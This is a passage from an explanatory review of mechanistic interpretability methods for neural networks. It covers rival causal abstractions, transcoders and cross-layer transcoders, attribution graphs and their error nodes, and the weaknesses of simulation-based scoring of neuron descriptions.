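**Restricting the map** works when the restriction holds for the network. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a logic task with two algorithms that always give the same answer: "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)". They trained some networks to use the first and others to use the second, then scored both algorithms on each network's second layer.

| The network's algorithm | Linear map, true algorithm | Linear map, rival | Non-linear map |
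|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | About 1 | About 0.75 | Near 1 for both |
| b and (a or c) | About 1 | About 0.65 | Near 1 for both |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map could barely distinguish the algorithms. But training had assigned each variable to its own fixed set of neurons, which is ideal for a linear map. Networks trained in the ordinary way may store some variables differently. Sutter's team cites several findings against assuming that every representation is linear, including Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that numbers are represented as a helix. In such a network, the true algorithm might score poorly with a linear map, and the low score wouldn't show whether the algorithm was wrong or the map was unsuitable.

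Adding interventions settles the example with nodes A and B, but in the XOR network, each of the 159 matches passed every swap that its own algorithm specified. Only swaps for which the rival explanations predict different results can separate them. Even these swaps can't help if the map is unrestricted, because the theorem covers every swap that researchers can build from activations on real inputs.

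Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that an explanation account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. This would have ruled out A alone, but it would also rule out most explanations of language models, because they are incomplete. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) raises a related objection to exact causal abstraction. An algorithm either is an abstraction of the network or isn't, which makes partial explanations hard to assess.

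Testing on unfamiliar inputs seems the most useful way to guard against false matches in random networks. In the main name experiments, the training and test sentences were different but shared many names. When Sutter's team used entirely separate sets of names, even a complex map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This suggests that the earlier success on the random model depended on the shared names.

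Generalisation doesn't always identify the right algorithm, though. In the logic task, the non-linear map fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly on new examples too. Those examples came from the same distribution as the training data, and the team doesn't report a harder test. A map that works on new inputs reflects a regularity in the network, but more than one algorithm may describe that regularity.

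The last response is to accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Explanations can also differ in their level of detail without conflict. For example, "The model finds the state and then its capital" and a list of the attention heads that move the information can both be true. But differences in detail don't explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail.

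Pragmatists may accept several explanations that pass the same tests, provided that each is good enough for its intended use. Any of the three circuits that pass the faithfulness test can be used to predict what the network with nodes A and B will output. But the circuits differ on whether B can replace A, which an engineer needs to know before trying to disable the behaviour by removing A. If the behaviour were dangerous, an engineer who trusted the smaller circuit would remove A and leave the behaviour fully working.

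### Reporting every explanation that passes

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but researchers can still look for rivals deliberately.

1. Decide which differences matter. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" usually doesn't, but moving a variable to a different layer usually does.
2. Search for alternatives as hard as for the favored explanation. One can repeat the search with other random seeds and ablation methods, or disable the circuit already found and look for another that does the same job. For a proposed algorithm, one can fit at least one rival with the same kind of map and the same amount of training, and fit both to a random network as well.
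3. Look for an intervention or an unfamiliar input on which the surviving explanations make different predictions, and run it.
4. Report all the explanations that remain, along with how the search was done and what it left out.
5. Claim only what the remaining explanations have in common.

The fifth step often leaves a weaker but still useful claim. After the faithfulness test alone, a researcher can say that either A or B is enough to produce the output, but not that the network relies on A. For the XOR circuit with 24 interpretations, the evidence supports saying that both first-layer neurons respond to how many inputs are 1, but not that either one is a "neither" gate.

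## Replacing parts of a model with a readable approximation

Many of the parts that make up a network's circuits are hard to read, so researchers can train a more readable part to do the same job, put it in place of the original and study the result. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to find the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But they traced that route in a replacement model, which can give the right answer by steps that the original never takes.

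### Transcoders

An SAE lists the features in an activation, but it doesn't show how an MLP turns one set of features into another. An SAE feature usually affects many neurons, and each neuron applies a non-linear function to the sum of its inputs, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP. It takes the vector that enters the MLP, activates a few features from a large learned set, and adds up their output directions to approximate the vector that leaves. These features replace the neurons in the description, and each has just one input direction and one output direction.

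In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

A year later, Olah (2025) wrote in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers had underappreciated how radical the change from SAEs to transcoders was. An SAE describes what an activation contains. If its features are readable and rebuild the activation, the description is valid, even if it is awkward for studying the computation. A transcoder is meant to describe how the MLP computes its outputs, and that description can be wrong even when the transcoder reproduces every output correctly.

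### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. To merge such chains, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the imitation of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

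$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^\ell$ is the list of feature activations there, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions that features from layer ℓ′ add at layer ℓ. As with an SAE, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, here summed over all layers.

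The team trained CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for an 18-layer research model. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and an error of 11.5 per cent.

Ameisen and colleagues then replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with its largest CLT and left attention running as usual. The copy and the original agreed on the most likely next token for about 50 per cent of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the team kept only those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Errors also accumulate, since a small mistake in an early layer changes the input to every later feature. Agreement of 50 per cent is impressive for a copy with fewer than 100 active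 features per token, but it is too low for researchers to assume that the copy explains any particular answer.

### Making the copy match on one prompt

To study a single prompt, the team builds a local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on that prompt.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from the others, at their recorded values. Freeze the scaling factors that normalise activations too.
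3. Replace each MLP with the CLT's approximation.
4. At each layer and position, subtract the approximation from the MLP's real output, and add the difference back as a constant.

Freezing also makes the copy much simpler. The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold, so the input to a feature t is a plain sum over the earlier nodes s:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct paths from s to t. Each term is one edge of an attribution graph. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from a "Texas" feature (an activation of 2 times a weight of 1.5), 1 from a "say a capital" feature, and 0.5 from the correction added in step 4. Its input is 4.5, and "Texas" supplies two-thirds of it.

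The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens, and error nodes, which carry the corrections. An error node has no inputs, so researchers can't trace an effect back past it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, usually a tenth of the total. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

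For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph contained two main paths. One led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other led from Jordan's name to features that promote basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path, as expected from the graph.

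### An exact match by construction

The local replacement model agrees with the original because error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss, so the agreement is no evidence that the two work alike. Suppose an MLP's output is a single number, 10, and the transcoder gives 8. The error node supplies the other 2. If a researcher then perturbs an earlier feature and the MLP's real output rises to 20, the error node still supplies 2, so the replacement matches the MLP only if the transcoder now gives 18.

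| | Real MLP | Transcoder | Error node | Replacement's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| After the perturbation | 20 | 14 | 2 | 16 |

The first row would match for any transcoder, even one that always gave 0, whose error node would be 10. The two models differ in the second row, where the real output rises by 10 and the replacement's by only 6. The error node can't make up the gap because it stays fixed at its value from the unperturbed run. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, such as a tangent line, which meets a curve at one point and can differ from it everywhere else.

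### How well the graphs predict the real model

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' direct input that comes from tokens and features rather than errors, with influential nodes given more weight. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For example, the output might get 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error node, and that feature might get 80 per cent of its input from the prompt and 20 per cent from another error node. The completeness score is then 0.8, and the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

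On one example prompt, the CLT's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Completeness was similar, but the per-layer transcoders form longer chains, which give errors more places to enter.

Neither score involves changing anything in the original model, so a high score can't establish that the mechanisms match. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the original model's, and that the difference would appear only on inputs unlike that data.

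They therefore ran two broader tests on the 18-layer model. In one, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. Some of that agreement is nearly guaranteed, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from fixed weights. The test is informative mainly about indirect effects, where a change in feature A alters B and the change in B alters C.

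The other test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, faster in the size of the changes than in their direction. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLPs' outputs better but showed signs of matching the effects of perturbations slightly worse. A lower reconstruction error is therefore a poor reason to trust one CLT's graphs over another's.

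Individual case studies often look better than these averages. When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The team also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change an answer, and typically reported the range of layers with the largest effect. A success therefore shows that the features can push the answer in the predicted direction, but is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at their normal strength.

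### What frozen attention and error nodes hide

Freezing attention hides part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to this answer but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The reason is presumably that "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

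Error nodes can leave just as much unexplained. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The CLT's training data probably included little text like this.

Ordinary graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, recognizing a familiar name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku invents facts about someone, a researcher has to find out why those features were inactive, but the graph leaves them out.

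### The right output by a different method

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism. The original layer returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers those neurons almost exactly. Olah then made about 5 per cent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else.

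The transcoder then learned a feature that responds to the repeated input as a whole and produces the entire output for it. Training favors this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The original layer has no such feature and processes the repeated input the same way as any other.

A small change to the input exposes the difference. In the original layer, the first output depends only on the first input. In the transcoder, lowering the second input weakens the memorised feature, and the first output falls with it. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, records exactly this. Olah therefore proposed "Jacobian matching", which adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

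$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Calculating it in full for a real model would take a lot of compute, but testing random directions gives an estimate with far less. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly wrong.

Olah presents the result as very preliminary. A transcoder might learn to manipulate its Jacobian through barely active features with large weights. A perfect match may be undesirable, because when a network spreads several features over the same neurons, its Jacobian includes many side effects that an explanation should leave out. The penalty also constrains only small changes, while interventions on language models are usually large.

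### Skipping a step

Letting a feature write to many layers gives CLTs a further weakness. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) set a two-layer network's weights by hand so that they knew its algorithm. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them.

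The team's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but it never activated a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four features each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the answer true and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, ablating the second-layer neuron removes the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained on the same data, preserved both steps of the computation.

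This shortcut adds little to the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, which depends on the length of a vector that joins all of a feature's output directions end to end. If a feature writes to several layers with equal strength, that length grows with the square root of the number of layers, so writing to four layers instead of one only doubles it. Four separate features would incur about four times the penalty of one. Training therefore favors features that do as much as possible early on.

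Evidence from real models is weaker. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer showed no such imbalance. Lange and colleagues also compared the two methods on Gemma-2-2B's memory of the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The graph from separate transcoders combined general features for lists of present-tense verbs with features for words such as "sell", while the CLT's graph contained little except memorisation.

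The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell" in the licence, with similar results in an invented one. This is good evidence that the features influence Gemma's grammar, and Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to them in the CLT's graph. But nobody knows how Gemma recalls the licence, and they accept that the CLT could be right in this case. The disagreement is visible only when the graphs are compared.

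The most direct fix, which Lange and colleagues hadn't tested, would be to penalise each output direction separately, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty. A commenter on their post who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Researchers can already check a suspicious graph against the original model by cutting the connection between two layers. The behaviour should break if the second layer depends on the first layer's result, but not if both layers only reinforce the same feature.

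### Reconstruction and replacement

A transcoder can be good at reconstruction, which means reproducing the MLP's output vector, or at replacement, which means preserving the whole model's predictions when it takes the MLP's place. Suppose an MLP outputs (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. A transcoder that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of only 1 but loses the number those layers use, while one that outputs (0, 1) has a squared error of 100 but leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

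In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured both qualities for transcoders and for a much simpler surrogate made from the model's own neurons. For each token, they kept the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features because each responds to a different input direction. They scored reconstruction by the share of variance left unexplained and replacement by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap.

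Without further training, the neurons' reconstruction on Gemma 3 4B was worse than always predicting the average output. Ameisen and colleagues had likewise found that neurons above a threshold did worse than transcoders on every measure they tried. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct each layer's output, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still left much more variance unexplained. Further corrections improved reconstruction but not KL divergence. The same pattern appeared in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

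Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behavior. An approximation can also miss something that matters. The linear surrogates in *Faithful to What?* captured most of a network's output but not what made it accurate. The comparison between transcoders and neurons favors the neurons in one respect, because the neurons' correction was trained partly on KL divergence, which the standard transcoder objective doesn't include. Fine-tuning the transcoders in the same way would show how much of the neurons' lead comes from this difference in training.

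The paper's subtitle, *Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise*, refers to a comparison of the weights of features and neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, 5.9 per cent of a transcoder's features met this standard, but they accounted for 57.9 per cent of all feature activations. In the 27B model, the figures were 37.1 and 82.8 per cent. Early layers had far fewer neuron features.

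Neuron features also recur more reliably across training runs. Two transcoders trained from different random starting points, each with about a million features, had only about 22,000 features in common. That is close to the 20,480 you get by counting each neuron in the layer once for each sign, but only about half of the shared features were neuron features. In smaller transcoders, neuron features usually made up most of the shared features.

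Shabalin and Piotrowski then used Olah's idea as a test, comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. The overall alignment was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. Neuron features had an advantage because an MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum of one contribution per neuron. The other features added almost nothing, which is more surprising because a feature that captured a real combination of neurons should also improve the match. The test covers only small changes, and they didn't systematically check the same features with interventions.

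One case study did include an intervention. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons. Ablating those features' contributions reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Other transcoder features in the same part of the activation had no strong effect.

Transcoders are still much better than neurons at isolating specific concepts, such as a particular two-word phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the best feature for each of 1,500 phrases. The text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase 75.6 per cent of the time for a transcoder, and almost never for neurons. The researchers are unsure whether the model represents these phrases as separate features. Graphs built from neurons also relied more on error nodes than graphs from one of the two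 kinds of transcoder they tested. A sensible rule is to use the corrected neurons as a baseline and credit the transcoder only with improvements over that baseline.

### Image models

Replacement seems to work better in some image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The CLTs typically explained between 89 and 95 per cent of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. CLIP largely kept its accuracy at classifying images when CLTs replaced the MLPs in later layers, or in every layer but only for the token that summarises the image.

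This differs less from the 50 per cent agreement in language models than it seems to, because small errors are less likely to change a choice among 100 categories than a choice of the next token from a whole vocabulary. In some cases the model with CLTs was more accurate than the original. That may be useful in practice, but it counts slightly against the CLT as an explanation, because a faithful copy would also reproduce the original's mistakes.

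Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built attribution graphs for FLUX.1, which generates images from written prompts. Error nodes were a bigger problem here. In graphs that explain image features, readable features accounted for 46 per cent of the total and error nodes for 30 per cent. Readable features accounted for 84 per cent in graphs that explain text features.

They also tested whether the graph was better than simpler methods for choosing which features to intervene on. FLUX tends to draw some objects in red whatever colour the prompt specifies. For example, "a white stop sign" comes out red. On eight such prompts, it used the specified colour in 36.2 per cent of images. Suppressing the feature for red raised this to 56.2 per cent. Suppressing three more features from the red feature's attribution graph raised it to 82.1 per cent.

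Any three extra features might have helped, so Mazur and colleagues also tried the three that were most often active together with the red feature, which they could choose without a graph. These reached 76.7 per cent, which was not significantly different from the result for the graph's features. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image judged that the graph's features destroyed the object in 13.8 per cent of images, compared with 21.7 per cent for the simpler choice. But for "a blue strawberry on a white plate", the graph's features destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images.

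## Scoring descriptions by simulating a neuron's activity

Researchers need to label a circuit's parts before they can interpret it. Marks and colleagues labelled 86 nodes by hand, but GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, has 307,200 MLP neurons, which is too many to label that way. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe every one of these neurons and then grade the descriptions. Researchers have since used the same approach on SAE features.

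### How the score works

The method uses GPT-4 in two roles, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes.

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and record how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 texts on which the neuron fires most strongly, along with the activations, and ask for a short description, such as "days of the week".
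3. Give the description, without any activations, to a second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator. It predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of some test texts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If $a_t$ is the real activation on token t and $s_t$ is the simulated one, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

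where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Suppose the text is "See you Monday or Tuesday" and the neuron's real activations on the five words are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2). The simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) from the description "the word Monday". Both lists average 2. The top of the fraction is 60 and the bottom is √48 × √80, or about 62, so the score is about 0.97, even though the description misses one of the two words on which the neuron fires. The strong activation on "Monday" dominates the sums, and the weak one on "Tuesday" has little effect. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the prediction, so (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) would get the same score.

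Even so, the vast majority of descriptions of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work. Over 1,000 reached 0.8, the level at which a description should account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger models, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. These results are from 2023, and both the models and the tools have changed a great deal since.

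### What a high score can miss

Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain no activity to predict. The OpenAI team therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of a neuron's strongest examples and random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that such a mixture rarely exposes a description that is too broad. In their example, a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The score uses five of the strongest examples, which all contain "2000", and five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is

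$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

So the description would get a perfect score about 99.5 per cent of the time, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, similarly describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall, meaning that a description gains more from covering the texts on which the neuron fires than it loses from covering too many others.

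Weak activations can matter more than the correlation suggests. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of a neuron's activations accounts for only a very small share of its effect on the network. The inputs that activate it less strongly were often very different from the ones that activate it most, and couldn't be reliably predicted from them.

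The score also doesn't measure what the neuron does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might make the model capitalise the next word or help it count sentences. The same description could fit either case. OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring description records a correlation, and could predict the neuron's activity very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

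The score also depends on the simulator, which may misapply a good description, or predict well from a vague one because it is good at guessing which words tend to stand out. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) consider this a key limitation, because a high score could reflect either the description or the simulator's skill at matching patterns. The OpenAI team had a related worry, that descriptions might work as a code that GPT-4 understands and people don't. They found that people also preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, which makes such a code unlikely.

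### Detection, fuzzing and interventions

Simulation requires a language model to predict a number for every token, while other scoring methods require simpler judgments. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) used two that have become common, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads the description and judges which of several whole texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in each text are the ones that activate the feature. Heap and colleagues used a fuzzing score when they found that SAE features from trained and random networks scored alike. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its pipeline would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

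Detection scores depend heavily on which texts the researchers include. Texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron are a much better test than random texts. Suppose the neuron that fires only on "2000" is described as "years". If the test contains five texts with "2000" and five random ones with no years, the scoring model gets all ten right. If the other five each contain a different year, it predicts that the neuron fires on all ten, and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

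To find out whether a description's errors affect the network, researchers have to intervene. Bills and colleagues proposed replacing a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and comparing the model's outputs:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m_{\text{sim}}(x),\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m_{\text{mean}}(x),\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

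Here m(x) is the model's usual set of output probabilities on text x, $m_{\text{sim}}$ is the set with simulated activations, and $m_{\text{mean}}$ is the set with the neuron fixed at its average. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match. If the divergence from the usual output is 0.020 with the neuron fixed at its average and 0.005 with simulated activations, the score is 0.75. Missing "Tuesday" would lower this score a lot only if the weak activation had a large effect on the output. The calculation takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

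Steering scores start from the output instead. Researchers amplify a feature while the model writes, then check whether the resulting text fits the description.

| Score | What it compares | What a high score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicted and real activation on each token | Weak activations, and inputs the description wrongly includes |
| Detection | Predicted and real firing in whole texts | Which token activates the neuron, and how strongly |
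| Fuzzing | Judgements of marked tokens with real firing | How strongly the neuron fires |
| Ablation | Outputs with simulated and real activations | What the neuron contributes to the output |
| Steering | The description and text written with the feature amplified | Which inputs normally activate the feature |

Simulation was still the most widespread automated score when Feldhus and Kopf surveyed the field in November 2025. They list eleven studies that used it and call for more causal tests.

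### Testing GPT-2's best descriptions

Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one. To look for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They also checked the test sentences by hand.

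On average, a neuron fired on 64 per cent of the examples that its description covered (the precision), and the description covered 50 per cent of the examples on which the neuron fired (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. So the descriptions contain information about their neurons, but they are often wrong. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

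The original simulation score didn't help identify the better descriptions, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This is less surprising given that every description in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate. The test is also strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had written the descriptions from the examples with the strongest activations.

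Some of the errors come from vague wording. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions include the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

They then tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they would run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is", insert the neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is", and check whether the model answered 2001. They studied numbers, verbs, times and places, which cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. For each concept, they selected groups of neurons by their description scores, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences.

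Swapping the neurons selected by description had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Numbers were the exception, but even there, swapping the neurons whose activations tracked the concept had a far larger effect. Part of the explanation is that GPT-2 spreads each concept over hundreds of neurons, and the team found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer as predicted. This can't explain the whole result, because in the first layer the 20 per cent of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, so there were useful neurons that the descriptions failed to pick out.

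### Descriptions that change with the dataset

A description can be accurate for one collection of texts and wrong for another. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated individual neurons. Neuron 221 appeared to respond to different things depending on whether the sentences came from Quora, Wikipedia or books. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets.

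Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations, and partly to the fact that any collection of text contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to both questions and dates. Its strongest examples would probably be questions on Quora and dates in an encyclopedia. A simulation score wouldn't expose the problem if the test texts came from the same collection as the examples, but testing the description on a different kind of text is an easy check. They found the same illusion for combinations of neurons, so switching from neurons to other directions doesn't avoid it.

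### The case that neurons are readable after all

Many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying SAE features, partly because neurons scored low. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata had the initial idea for OpenAI's neuron descriptions and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread the evidence.

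Much of the essay is about InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons became a standard example of superposition because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to *推翻一切！* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, foxes' faces, flames and jets of water from fireboats also activate it, and round shapes such as wheels push its activation in the opposite direction. The older method for visualising neurons generated the image that activated a neuron most, and tended to add fur and whiskers because the training set contained so many animals.

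Cammarata also found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, but 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret after changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same. Leiphone reports that Cammarata then cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If superposition were right, each of the 10 neurons should have responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. Instead, they stayed interpretable but covered broader categories, such as curves and rings at any angle. This is perhaps the best evidence in the essay, because the result could easily have supported superposition, though it comes from one layer of an image model.

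The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In the 2023 project, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

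These figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure improvement in any one of them. The essay acknowledges that the 90 per cent depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata offers the number as a rough guide and doesn't think it matters much.

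The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to new, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Almost any two concepts can be linked by some chain of associations, so finding a plausible chain afterwards is weak evidence that the neuron developed that way. Cammarata's account is easier to test when researchers can follow a neuron through training and check whether the intermediate steps appeared in order.

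### Tests of the new descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, provides more systematic evidence. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways.

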